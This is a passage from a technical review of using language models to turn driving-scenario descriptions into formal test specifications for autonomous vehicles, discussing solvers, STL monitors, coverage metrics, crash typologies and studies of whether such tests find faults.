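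Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are heading for a point where their paths cross. The test requires the oncoming car to start braking when it is 20 m from that point and the ego vehicle is 30 m from it. The ego vehicle starts 60 m away at 12 m/s, so it should reach the 30 m mark after 2.5 seconds. If the oncoming car starts 45 m away, it has to cover 25 m in that time, so the solver sets its speed to 10 m/s.

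After one second, the system under test slows the ego vehicle to 10 m/s. The ego vehicle is now 48 m away and needs another 1.8 seconds to reach the 30 m mark. If the oncoming car kept its speed, it would reach its own mark when the ego vehicle was still 33 m away, and the test would begin 3 m too early. The solver therefore lowers the oncoming car's average speed over the remaining 15 m to about 8.3 m/s, so that both vehicles reach their marks at the same time.

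Rong and colleagues ran four scenarios with and without repeated solving, and the success rate was 23% higher with it. In one scenario, a car ahead was supposed to turn into a driveway when it was 50 m in front of the ego vehicle. Repeated solving made the car wait, whereas without it the car turned while the ego vehicle was still far away. Only two of the four scenarios benefited much. In the other two, the trigger did not depend on how the ego vehicle drove, and one of these did slightly worse because the solver sometimes found no solution. The researchers wrote the constraints by hand to exclude translation errors, so the 23% is evidence for the solver but not for GPT-5's ability to interpret English.

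The main benchmark does include the translation. It consists of 80 descriptions of encounters between the ego vehicle and one other vehicle at an intersection. The researchers used 20 of them for development. The system had a higher success rate than ProSim, a learned traffic model. ProSim could not handle the descriptions directly, so Rong and colleagues gave it waypoints from their own solver's plans. It still often got the timing wrong, for example by accelerating too slowly to meet the ego vehicle at the crossing point.

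These descriptions are unusual English. In place of "near the intersection", they contain expressions such as `initial_ego_distance_behind_intersection_m`, a named variable whose unit is metres. The cut-in sentence in this style would be something like:

```
Once the gap between the ego vehicle and the car in the next lane
falls to bumper_gap_m, that car moves over, taking lane_change_duration_s.
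```

Whoever wrote the description has already decided which quantities matter, where to measure them and in what units. Those decisions are the difficult part of formalizing "closely", and the language model no longer has to make them. The description is close to a logical scenario without the parameter ranges. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can turn parameterized English into constraints, but they don't show that it can do the same with the sentence a safety engineer would write first.

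Even these careful descriptions contain mistakes. In two of the published ones, the ego vehicle drives straight, although the accompanying list of scenarios has it turning right. A model that translated these two perfectly would produce the wrong scenarios, and only someone who knew the list would notice.

Rong and colleagues wrote a program by hand to decide whether a run succeeded. Given a description and a recorded run, it checks the routes, the interaction and the trigger, with two levels of tolerance for distances and times. They call the program a best effort to capture the intent of the descriptions, and regard producing such checks from natural language as an open research question. Each kind of description in the benchmark therefore also has a formal version written by a person, and the success rate measures agreement with that version.

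When the solver finds no motion that satisfies the constraints, it tries again with looser tolerances, much as a repair in *AURORA* may relax a threshold. The separate success check keeps its own tolerance, so a run can still fail if the solver loosened its tolerances too far.

### Giving each vehicle its own part of the formula

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues from Huawei and the Technical University of Munich had language models write the STL formulas. Their method starts from an ordinary traffic scene, either recorded or generated by a diffusion model trained on such recordings. An optimizer then changes the scene as little as possible to satisfy the formulas.

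One vehicle, the attacker, creates the danger. The method also generates a response for the ego vehicle to show that the danger is avoidable, so that a crash counts against the system under test when it later takes the ego vehicle's place.

An optimizer that may move both vehicles finds an easy way out. The formula for a cut-in scenario includes the condition that the ego vehicle must not touch the attacker, and the cheapest way to satisfy it is to move the attacker away. The danger disappears along with the cut-in. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by giving every clause an owner, the only vehicle that the optimizer may move to satisfy it. A clause also lists the other vehicles whose positions it may use. This is what they mean by "role-typed". In simplified form, the main clauses for a cut-in are:

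| Clause | Owner | May use | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker | Ego vehicle | Between 1 and 4 s, the attacker is within 0.5 m of the middle of the ego vehicle's lane and stays there for 0.8 s, with a gap of 1 to 15 m. The gap is shorter than the safe distance. |
| Observation | Attacker | No other vehicle | The attacker has moved more than 0.5 m sideways, for at least 0.4 s. |
| Response | Ego vehicle | Attacker | From 0.6 s after the attack becomes observable, the ego vehicle stays clear of the attacker. |
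| Recovery | Ego vehicle | Attacker | The ego vehicle regains a safe distance before the end of the run. |

The optimizer first moves the attacker while the ego vehicle stays on its original course. Once the attack satisfies its clauses, the optimizer fixes the attacker's path and finds the moment when the attack became observable. It can then change the ego vehicle's path, but only starting 0.6 seconds after that moment, to allow for reaction time.

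Zeng and colleagues tested ownership and the fixed order on 400 cases, using specifications they had written themselves. Separate programs, called judges, decided whether each result was valid, which required, among other things, a real threat and a collision-free response. With both ownership and the fixed order, 71% of attempts were valid, compared with 1% without ownership. When the optimizer kept ownership but solved for both vehicles at once, 66% were valid, but the attacker chased an ego vehicle that was already responding. In 41% of those cut-ins, the attacker would have hit an ego vehicle that did not react, although the specification requires only an unsafe gap. With the fixed order, this happened in at most 1% of cut-ins.

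### Checking and comparing the drafts

When a language model drafts the specification, a type checker examines it before the optimizer starts. It rejects a draft for any of five reasons:

- It contains unknown terms, or times outside the run.
- A clause has no permitted owner, or depends on a vehicle that it does not list.
- The ego vehicle's clauses use the attacker's position before the attack is observable.
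- There is no attack, or the original scene already satisfies the attack clause.
- A speed or acceleration is outside the physical limits.

The observability rule catches errors that are easy to overlook. For example, if the clause "The ego vehicle never touches the attacker" applies from the first second, the optimizer can make the ego vehicle avoid an attack it could not yet have seen. The checker returns an error that names the clause, and the model has three rounds to correct it.

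The drafting experiment used six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The descriptions came from NHTSA's list of typical crash situations, with three paraphrases of each. For comparison, the same models also wrote loss code, which calculates a penalty from the vehicles' movements for the optimizer to reduce. The judges accepted 152 of 698 attempts (22%) with STL and 100 of 698 (14%) with loss code.

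The advantage of STL is less certain than these totals suggest. Before the runs, Zeng and colleagues chose as their main comparison the official descriptions of the 12 crash types that all the models ran, with each model counting equally. The difference in that comparison was 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +14, which is compatible with no advantage. Loss code also did better, with 124 valid attempts, when it used a different rule for the size of the optimizer's steps. The STL version also solved for the attacker first, while the code version optimized everything together, so the experiment compares two pipelines and not just two languages, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

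The type checker rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts, including 61 that could not have run. Of the rejected drafts, 3 gave valid scenarios when run unchanged, and 15 did after checking and repair. Most of the failures remain unexplained, because the other 587 drafts passed the checker at the first attempt.

The most common cause of failure was a clause that looked correct. The optimizer could not satisfy a road clause in 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached it. A typical draft required the attacker to be on the road from the start, but defined "the road" as the one the ego vehicle was on. A car that emerges from a side street starts on a different road, so it violates the clause before it moves. The type checker does not catch this error because the clause is well formed.

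### How much depends on the draft

If a description specified a single test, it would produce equivalent drafts each time. Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of drafts made from the same description and the same stretch of recorded traffic. In 75 pairs, at least one draft led to a valid scenario, and in 52 of those the other did not. Of the 98 valid drafts in these pairs, 46 had a valid partner, so when one draft worked, a second draft from the same description worked slightly less than half the time.

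The two drafts may sometimes have had the same meaning, because a small difference in a threshold can decide whether the optimizer succeeds. The traffic scene also mattered. For several crash types, about half the attempts were valid in one scene and none were in another. Whatever the cause, if the pipeline fails to produce a dangerous left turn, the tester cannot tell from one attempt whether the situation is impossible on that road or the draft was poor.

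The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites work in which descriptions with the same meaning but different phrasing led to different scenarios. It also reports inconsistent results when researchers changed the language model inside the same pipeline. A test plan that contains only the description is therefore not repeatable. The tester also needs to keep the generated specification, and preferably to generate it several times and compare the results before relying on any of them.

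### What a monitor can certify

A monitor evaluates a formula on a run. The verdict may not be settled while the run is still in progress, so Neurohr and colleagues describe monitors that return true, false or unknown. For example, if the formula requires a car to cut in eventually but sets no time limit, and the simulation stops after 20 seconds without a cut-in, the verdict should be unknown. Adding a deadline to the formula avoids this, but someone has to choose the deadline.

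When the formula is good, the monitor's acceptances are very reliable. In the 400 cases with hand-written specifications, the monitor of Zeng and colleagues accepted 204 scenarios, and the independent judges found 203 of them valid. It also rejected 81 of the 284 scenarios that the judges considered valid. Rejecting a valid scenario wastes computing time, which is less serious for a tester than accepting an invalid one that could then be used as evidence in a safety case.

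When a language model drafts the specification, the monitor's verdict is only as reliable as that draft. Zeng and colleagues show six scenarios from drafted specifications. The judges accepted all six, but the monitor accepted only three. The other three take place at junctions, where the attacker has to leave the ego vehicle's road. The monitor correctly reported that these runs violated their formulas, but the formulas were wrong.

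The opposite error is more dangerous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example from a user with a background in formal logic. The requirement was that a vehicle's speed should exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. The correct formula is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v > 100)$$

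The user connected the two parts with an implication instead, roughly "if the speed exceeds 100, it stays above 100". A parked car satisfies this because its speed never exceeds 100, so the monitor would return "true" for it without any error in the calculation.

Automatic checks on the formula catch only some of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested a specialized translator from English into linear temporal logic. Of the translator's formulas, 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. So at most about a third of the formulas that passed every check had the right meaning. Stronger models would probably do better, but these checks still wouldn't establish whether a formula has the intended meaning.

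A formula can also match the wording of a description without serving its purpose. Zeng and colleagues' specification for a braking car ahead required that car to brake hard enough that the ego vehicle would hit it if the ego vehicle did not react. The optimizer made the smallest change that satisfied this requirement, so the collision would come late in the run. To avoid it, the ego vehicle needed a median deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. When the researchers added a clause requiring a more urgent situation, the median rose to as much as 2 m/s², while the number of valid scenarios in 100 cases fell from 73 to 64. The monitor was correct both times, but someone had to look at the scenarios to discover that the first version was too easy.

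Looking at the scenarios is a more dependable check than reading the formula. In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants were nearly as confident in their wrong answers about STL specifications as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Independent judges are a better safeguard than reading the formula, because a separate program is unlikely to repeat the formula's mistakes. But Zeng and colleagues wrote their own judges and note that these share the intent of the specification. If a team misunderstands a description and writes both the formula and the judge, the wrong scenario can pass both.

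## How much of the space of dangerous situations descriptions reach

Every scenario in a test plan could run exactly as its author intended, and the plan could still leave out the one situation in which the system under test fails. Coverage measures how much of a defined set of situations the tests exercise:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{situations in the set that at least one test exercises}}{\text{situations in the set}}$$

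Coverage is difficult to measure because nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out. Testers therefore have to measure it against a smaller set. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) adopt two conditions from an earlier proposal: a coverage measure must give a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios simulated fail the first condition because neither has an upper limit. The number of failures found also fails it, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

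### What testers can count

Five denominators are in use or have been proposed:

| What the tester counts | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Combinations of values tested ÷ combinations possible | What the other road users do |
| Parameter ranges of a logical scenario | Cells containing a test ÷ feasible cells | Quantities that are not parameters, and differences within a cell |
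| Crash types | Sum of the crash shares of the types tested | Near misses, and crashes that human drivers do not have |
| Traffic disturbances in ISO 34502 | Classes tested ÷ 24 | How often each class occurs, and how severe it is |
| Recorded traffic | Moments that belong to a known kind of scenario ÷ all recorded moments | Anything that did not happen during the recording |

A cell combines one interval from each parameter range. According to Zeng and colleagues, ISO 34502 sorts disturbances by whether they affect perception, traffic or the vehicle's own motion. For motorway traffic, it combines three road sectors (main roadway, merge zone and departure zone), two behaviours of the ego vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four motions of a nearby vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating), giving 24 classes.

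The numerator needs care too, because a requested condition may not occur in the run. *WM-Cov* therefore defines valid coverage as

$$C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

where $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ is the set of conditions the tester asked for and $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ the set that occurred in plausible runs, not counting duplicates. In its main experiment with a generative simulator, 304 of 360 requests came out fully and 56 only in part. Counting the prompts would have overstated what the tests exercised.

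### Ten attributes with four values each

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, such as road type, rain and light, each with four values. That gives $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all one after another would take about two years.

Testers often count pairs of values instead, on the assumption that most failures need only one or two unusual conditions. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values. A complete test gives every attribute a value and so covers 45 of them, which means that covering all 720 takes at least $720/45 = 16$ tests. The actual minimum is somewhat higher, because 16 tests would suffice only if no pair of values appeared twice, which is impossible with more than five four-valued attributes.

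The sentence "a car cuts in on a motorway in heavy rain at night" specifies three of the ten attributes. It therefore fixes only three of the 45 pairs of attribute values. Each of the other 42 pairs includes at least one of the seven values it leaves out, so coverage depends heavily on how those values are chosen.

If the pipeline always fills in missing values with the same defaults, a pair of non-default values is tested only if it appears in a sentence. There are $45 \times 3 \times 3 = 405$ such pairs. At three pairs per sentence, the author needs at least 135 sentences to cover what a couple of dozen complete tests could. If a program instead draws the missing values at random, and the named values are also spread evenly, 100 sentences leave on average only about one of the 720 possible pairs untested. Short sentences can therefore cover pairs well, provided that a program varies the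 missing values and records what it drew.

A set of 30 tests can contain every pair of values for the ten attributes, but at most 3,600 of the 7,680 combinations of three. A system that fails only when rain, low sun and worn lane markings coincide may pass all 30 tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore lets testers require every combination of two or of three values among the influential factors. It builds the tests with covering arrays, which are tables that fit all such combinations into few rows.

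Counting single values is an even weaker measure. Four tests can use every value of all ten attributes once, but they contain only 180 of the 720 pairs. The overall score in *WM-Cov* is a weighted average of single-value coverage and pair coverage. With equal weights, those four tests would score 62.5% despite covering only four of about a million combinations.

Some combinations don't belong in the total used to calculate coverage. For example, de Gelder and colleagues mention that a cut-in is far less likely on a single-lane road. If the tester keeps such combinations, coverage can't reach 100%, but removing too many raises the score without any new tests.

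### Full coverage with easy tests

Attribute combinations contain no events, so a tester also has to vary the event itself. Take the cut-in from the earlier sections, with a speed difference of 0 to 10 m/s and a gap of 3 to 25 m. Splitting each range in half, at 5 m/s and 14 m, gives four cells. These four tests put one in each:

| Speed difference | Gap | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 m | 0.05 m/s² |
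| 1 m/s | 20 m | 0.03 m/s² |
| 6 m/s | 10 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 6 m/s | 20 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Coverage is 100%, yet no test requires more than gentle braking. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* adds a rule that at least one test must use each boundary of each interval. Three more tests, with speed differences and gaps of 0 m/s and 3 m, 5 m/s and 14 m, and 10 m/s and 25 m, satisfy the rule, but the hardest of them requires braking at only 2 m/s². The dangerous combination of a high speed difference and a short gap remains untested. Smaller cells would bring the tests closer to it, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

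A percentage of cells is a poor measure of danger unless someone has already worked out which quantity makes the situation dangerous. Here that quantity is the required deceleration, and dividing its range into intervals would show the gap immediately. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly criticizes the usual methods for choosing parameter values for lacking a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

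### A count of US crash types

A crash typology has the advantage that its entries are dangerous by definition. NHTSA published one in 2007 with 37 types of pre-crash situation and the share of crashes that each accounts for. If $w_k$ is the share of type $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the tests include that type and 0 otherwise, coverage is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{37} w_k\, c_k$$

Zeng and colleagues applied this measure to their pipeline, in which a language model drafts an STL specification from a description. Of the 37 types, 23 involve another road user, and these account for 71.3% of crashes. The available maps and recordings could express 16 types (57.8%), and 11 of those yielded at least one valid scenario (46.9%). The rest dropped out at different stages:

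| Outcome | Types | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |
| Attempted, but no valid scenario | 5 | 10.9% |
| Not expressible with the available data | 7 | 13.5% |
| Single vehicle, object, animal or evasive manoeuvre | 14 | 28.7% |

None of these losses is due to a limit of English, since every type already has a short English name, such as "Lead Vehicle Stopped". Two of the seven inexpressible types needed traffic-light states that the recorded scenes lacked, and the other five needed road users or manoeuvres that were unavailable, such as a reversing car. The 14 types in the last row were excluded because the method creates danger by moving another road user.

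The five types failed for different reasons. For two of them, 48 attempts produced nothing valid, mainly because the drafts confined the attacker to the ego vehicle's road, the error described in the previous section. Those two types make up 6.5% of crashes, and a better translation might recover them. Another type, in which a turning vehicle meets a cyclist, had too few recordings with a turning ego vehicle.

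The 46.9% is also generous, because a single valid scenario counts as covering a whole type. Only 38 of the 304 attempts were valid. Four types had only one valid attempt each, and excluding them lowers the figure to 35.2%. "Lead Vehicle Stopped" adds its full 16.4% based on four valid attempts from one stretch of recorded traffic.

The percentage covered depends heavily on the denominator. If the types are not weighted by their share of crashes, 11 of 37 is 30%. Zeng and colleagues also compared the scenarios from their study with two catalogues written for testing. They had generated four of the seven car-to-car braking scenarios in Euro NCAP's 2023 protocols (57%), but by their own list only four of the 24 traffic classes in ISO 34502 (17%). Many of the ISO classes were again missing for lack of data. For example, the solver could satisfy a specification for a cut-out on an artificial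 scene, but the team had no suitable recording to run it on. A manufacturer who may choose the catalogue can therefore change the percentage a lot without running another test.

### Scenarios from recorded traffic

Scenarios can be taken from recordings of traffic instead of imagined. de Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, used drone footage of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. Their program treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for ten categories of scenario, such as a cut-in or a braking car ahead, and found over 200,000 scenarios.

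They then asked what share of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario:

$$\text{Coverage}_T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min\big(1, M(t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ is the number of scenarios in progress at moment $t$. The result was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or none matched a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%.

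De Gelder and colleagues warn that less useful categories can also bring the score to 100%. "Driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" together do so, even though the scenarios may contain no information about what a nearby car did. Errors by the detection program can also raise the score, since a falsely detected cut-in covers its moments just as a real one does.

Their measure for individual vehicles is harder to inflate in this way. It is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. Coverage was complete for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and up to 10 m ahead, but it dropped sharply once the count included vehicles behind the ego vehicle or two lanes away. The drop came from gaps in the catalogue that a safety engineer could miss even after reading its ten descriptions many times. No category gave a main part to a vehicle two lanes away,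 and only one allowed a main vehicle to stay behind throughout.

To connect recordings with an ODD, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to the scenarios and count combinations of tag and category:

$$\text{tag coverage} = \frac{\text{sum of } \min(x_{ij},\, n) \text{ over all tags } i \text{ and categories } j}{n \times \text{number of tags} \times \text{number of categories}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of scenarios in category $j$ with tag $i$, and $n$ is the number of examples the tester wants of each combination. With 18 tags and $n = 10$, coverage was 100%, but the tags are coarse. Of the 2,992 cut-ins, 1,348 have the tag for a vehicle more than 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, but this may be any vehicle nearby. Whether the ego vehicle had to brake depends on whether the car that cut in was slower, and the table of tags doesn't show how many of those cars were.

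All these measures are also limited to what was recorded, and the footage shows only cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which means that no important details are missing from the data. A database can have high coverage even if it lacks some vehicles' paths. They add that even full coverage of the ODD would not be enough if the vehicle meets conditions in service that the ODD leaves out.

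### Where the descriptions come from

Most descriptions in the translation experiments came from crash reports, regulations or language models, and each source has its own omissions.

Crash reports leave out near misses. If a car cuts in and the human driver behind brakes just in time, there is no report, although an automated system that reacts half a second later might crash. Crash reports also reflect the weaknesses of human drivers. The driver in the crash report used by Safa and colleagues fell asleep, which an automated system can't do, but automated systems have weaknesses that human drivers don't. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted reports of disengagements, in which an automated system stopped driving or a person took over. Planning accounted for 21% of the reports, perception for 17%, and localization, the vehicle's estimate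 of its own position, for 9%. Differences between the map and the road were among the five most common specific causes. A typology of human crashes gives such situations almost no weight.

Disengagement reports are also text, so this gap comes partly from choosing the wrong documents. A tester can easily write "the lane markings have moved since the map was made" after reading about such a case.

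Traffic rules and regulations describe conflicts that somebody foresaw, so they are a good source of test cases about who must give way at a junction. They are unlikely to cover a polished tanker lorry that reflects the road behind the ego vehicle, because human drivers don't need a rule about that.

Language models draw on all of this writing, which gives them breadth, but far more of it covers common situations than rare ones. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, the survey of 91 studies, lists weak generalization to under-represented data among the common limitations of generative models. This limitation matters here because testers most need help with rare situations.

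The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that studies using textual analysis of existing data to identify critical scenarios did not explicitly discuss the coverage of those scenarios.

### How varied model-written scenarios are

Later studies measure variety, mostly by comparing the scenarios with one another. *ReGen* (2025) compares the wording of generated driving scenarios, using the overlap of phrases and the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). By both measures, its scenarios were more varied than those of every baseline, including the CARLA Leaderboard's, which follow the NHTSA typology. This is evidence that a language model can write more varied descriptions than a standard benchmark contains, but the tests themselves may not be more varied, because two very different descriptions can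 lead to the same manoeuvre.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) measures variety closer to the tests themselves, by comparing "fingerprints" of the executable scenarios. One language model guides another towards scenarios that cause collisions. New scenarios had an average novelty of 0.547 across two setups, where 0 means a repeat of an earlier scenario in the same run and 1 means nothing in common with the earlier ones. Each run found about 404 distinct fingerprints among the scenarios that caused collisions, more than either baseline. *Teach-to-Crash* also reports that variability often compiles to similar executable behaviour, which gives moderate novelty but few distinct failures. Finding about 400 kinds of collision is useful to a tester, but the share of dangerous situations covered can't be calculated without knowing how many kinds exist.

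Diversity scores also depend on technical choices that are easy to overlook. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) criticizes a published score that averages each scenario's similarity to the one most like it in the set. Suppose a set contains ten quite different scenarios, and the tester adds a slight variation of each. The set now covers a little more, but its measured diversity drops sharply because every scenario has a near-duplicate.

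Other studies use "coverage" differently. In *Learning from Risk* (2025), the "long-tail coverage rate" is the share of generated scenarios that pass three thresholds for rarity, so a program that generated the same qualifying scenario a thousand times would score 100%. *Txt2Sce* (2025) turns accident reports into scenarios and then mutates them. It classifies the results by the same dimensions it mutates, so the classification shows how thoroughly the program varied those dimensions.

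*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores whole generators on six aspects of the ODD, including road types, vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, and the traffic rules of different regions. It notes that Text2Scenario's interface supports any scenario that text can express, but this describes what users could request. As the example with 135 sentences shows, such an interface still covers very little if users name three attributes at a time and defaults fill in the rest.

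### Lists of hazards and triggering conditions

Testers can also start from hazards and work back to the situations that cause them. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for instance because a camera works poorly when facing low sun. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific condition that exposes such a weakness. It also sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers have to check the known unsafe scenarios and look for unknown ones.

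ISO 21448 lists scenario factors, but Adee (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, notes that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard provides no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, still found no mature method for identifying them systematically.

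*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models small enough to run on a laptop to write test layouts for autonomous systems. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and writes a scenario. A second model critiques it, and a simulator runs the revised version. The first model then receives the measurements from the run and writes similar scenarios if the result was interesting, or something new if it wasn't. Afterwards, a clustering program groups the results to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.

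Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards than baseline generation techniques. Simulator feedback is probably important here, because it can reveal dangers that none of the documents describe. In one of their examples, an obstacle is hazardous only when other obstacles stand in particular places, which a model is unlikely to infer from text. But the search still starts from the written description of the environment, and the simulator contains only the objects somebody built into it.

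When language models analyse hazards without running anything, the results are weaker. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 hazard analyses set aside from a dataset of 3,000 from industrial projects. All follow ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and concern a car that accelerates unintentionally. Each prompt gave the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and nearby traffic, and the model had to describe the hazardous event. The models nearly always identified the people at risk. For the chain of events leading to the hazard, no model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a major cause was that the answers omitted critical details the prompt had supplied.

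The models were also unreliable at judging which hazards matter. Of the hazards that experts had assigned a safety level, the models put 14.9% in the class that needs no special safety measures when they answered directly, and 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning first. If a test team let such a model decide which scenarios to keep, it could lose a large part of its coverage in a step that looks like routine sorting. Newer models may do better, and the data contain only one kind of malfunction.

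A long list of hazards can also contain few testable situations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which language models carry out STPA, a method that derives hazards from how a system is controlled. In one early list, DeepSeek-V3 gave eight entries for a braking function, including collisions of differing severity, loss of consumer trust, fines and warranty claims for worn brakes. None describes a condition on the road that would lead to a collision, so later steps of the analysis must supply them. The tool's analysis of itself also identified undisclosed variation between runs as a hazard. A reviewer who sees only one list cannot tell what a second run would have added.

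### Whether formal specifications do better

A formal specification lets a tester count what the tests include. *AgentDrive* contains 300,000 scenarios written by a language model, and the tester can calculate exactly how they are spread over its seven dimensions, which include driver behaviour, road layout and traffic density. If the scenarios were written in free prose, the tester would first have to decide how dense the traffic is in each one.

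The count covers only the listed dimensions. If worn lane markings are not among them, the scenarios can cover every combination of all seven and never include worn markings. Hodge and colleagues make the same point about ODD specifications, which may not capture every possible scenario, whether they are written as text or as a model. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* similarly concluded that when methods cluster scenarios by numerical features, the choice of features limits their coverage.

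Catalogues built by experts may also be unrepresentative. Möhlmann and Sieper (2019), in *Abstract Scenarios DB Design*, describe how an expert combines models of road users with models of roads to build a catalogue of formal abstract scenarios. The catalogue's quality depends on the experts or automation used, and if that quality is unknown, a separate check is needed to show whether the catalogue is representative. They also advise against validating a catalogue with recorded data that was considered in building it, because the catalogue would naturally fit that data. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a database of scenarios from real traffic and states that completeness can be argued for an individual use but not for a whole database whose application is unknown. Different applications, such as a lane-keeping system and a city taxi, need different details.

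Testers sometimes rely on saturation instead. The stopping rule in *WM-Cov* allows testing to end when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and every required condition has been covered. If 300 independent scenarios from one generator contain nothing new, a tester can be 95% confident that new kinds make up less than about 1% of that generator's output. But this conclusion applies only to that generator. A language model that mostly produces common situations will reach saturation early, and the tester could mistake its narrow output for complete coverage. A second source, such as recorded traffic or disengagement reports, is a better check than more output from the first.

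Adee's method uses such a source and combines formal and informal work. Experts first draw a network of the conditions that they think affect a sensor system, and a program learns the probabilities from recorded data. Experts then examine scenes selected by a statistical test for conditions missing from the network, add what they find, and repeat the test. The formal model helps locate these scenes, but it cannot represent a missing condition until a person recognizes it in a scene and describes it.

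## Whether tests made from text find faults

A loose description may be good enough for a tester if the scenarios made from it expose defects that developers can repair. Crash reports and traffic rules are plentiful and easy to obtain, and a slightly wrong speed or gap does less harm when the aim is to find defects than when it is to approve a vehicle. A failure is a run in which the system under test does something wrong, such as hitting another car, and a fault is the defect that causes it. The number of failures in such tests can mislead, because one fault can cause hundreds of failures and a badly made scenario can cause failures in a system that has no fault.

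### A driving handbook as a source of tests

In *TARGET*, an early experiment with GPT-4, Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023) selected 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook, leaving out those that came with a figure, concerned parking or did not concern vehicles. GPT-4 turned each rule into a short structured description of the weather, road, signs and road users. A program then searched the maps in the CARLA simulator for matching stretches of road. CARLA could represent only 54 of the rules, even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks. Those 54 rules produced 217 scenarios on eight maps.

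The structured description also recorded what the ego vehicle should do, in terms such as "yield", "decelerate" or "keep lane". A monitor checked every run for this behaviour, for collisions, and for whether the vehicle reached its destination within 60 seconds. The researchers tested four driving systems:

| System | What it is | Rule violations | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | Adapted from CARLA's own traffic agent; receives the true positions of other road users | 104 | 14 | 45 |
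| MMFN | Research system that did well in CARLA's public challenge | 119 | 70 | 23 |
| LAV | Research system that did well in CARLA's public challenge | 69 | 2 | 70 |
| Autoware | Open-source system of industrial standard | 95 | 112 | 27 |

Slightly more than half of these 750 findings are rule violations, which were found mainly because of the text. A general check for collisions would miss a car that runs a stop sign on an empty road. The handbook supplied both the situation and the rule to check.

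After studying the recordings, Deng and colleagues identified three probable causes. MMFN sometimes wrongly located itself at a junction and hit the roadside. Autoware had difficulty detecting stationary or slow vehicles and ran into them. LAV slowed or stopped at junctions without traffic lights even when nobody was in front of it. The developers confirmed two of the three causes, and an existing bug report matched the other, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the developers confirmed the Autoware or the LAV problem. This is good evidence that tests made from prose can find real faults, but the researchers do not estimate how many of their 750 findings the three causes explain.

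LAV had by far the fewest collisions of the four, with 2 in 217 scenarios, partly because it sometimes did not drive. A collision count alone can therefore be a misleading measure of safety.

Some findings may be artifacts of the simulator. CARLA's map data label most broken lane lines as solid, so a system that changes lanes across a line that looks broken could appear to violate a rule. The study also doesn't compare its scenarios with handwritten or randomly generated ones. Three of the four systems often failed to give way or to stop at stop signs, and almost any set of junction tests would probably have revealed that.

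### Accident reports with a search behind them

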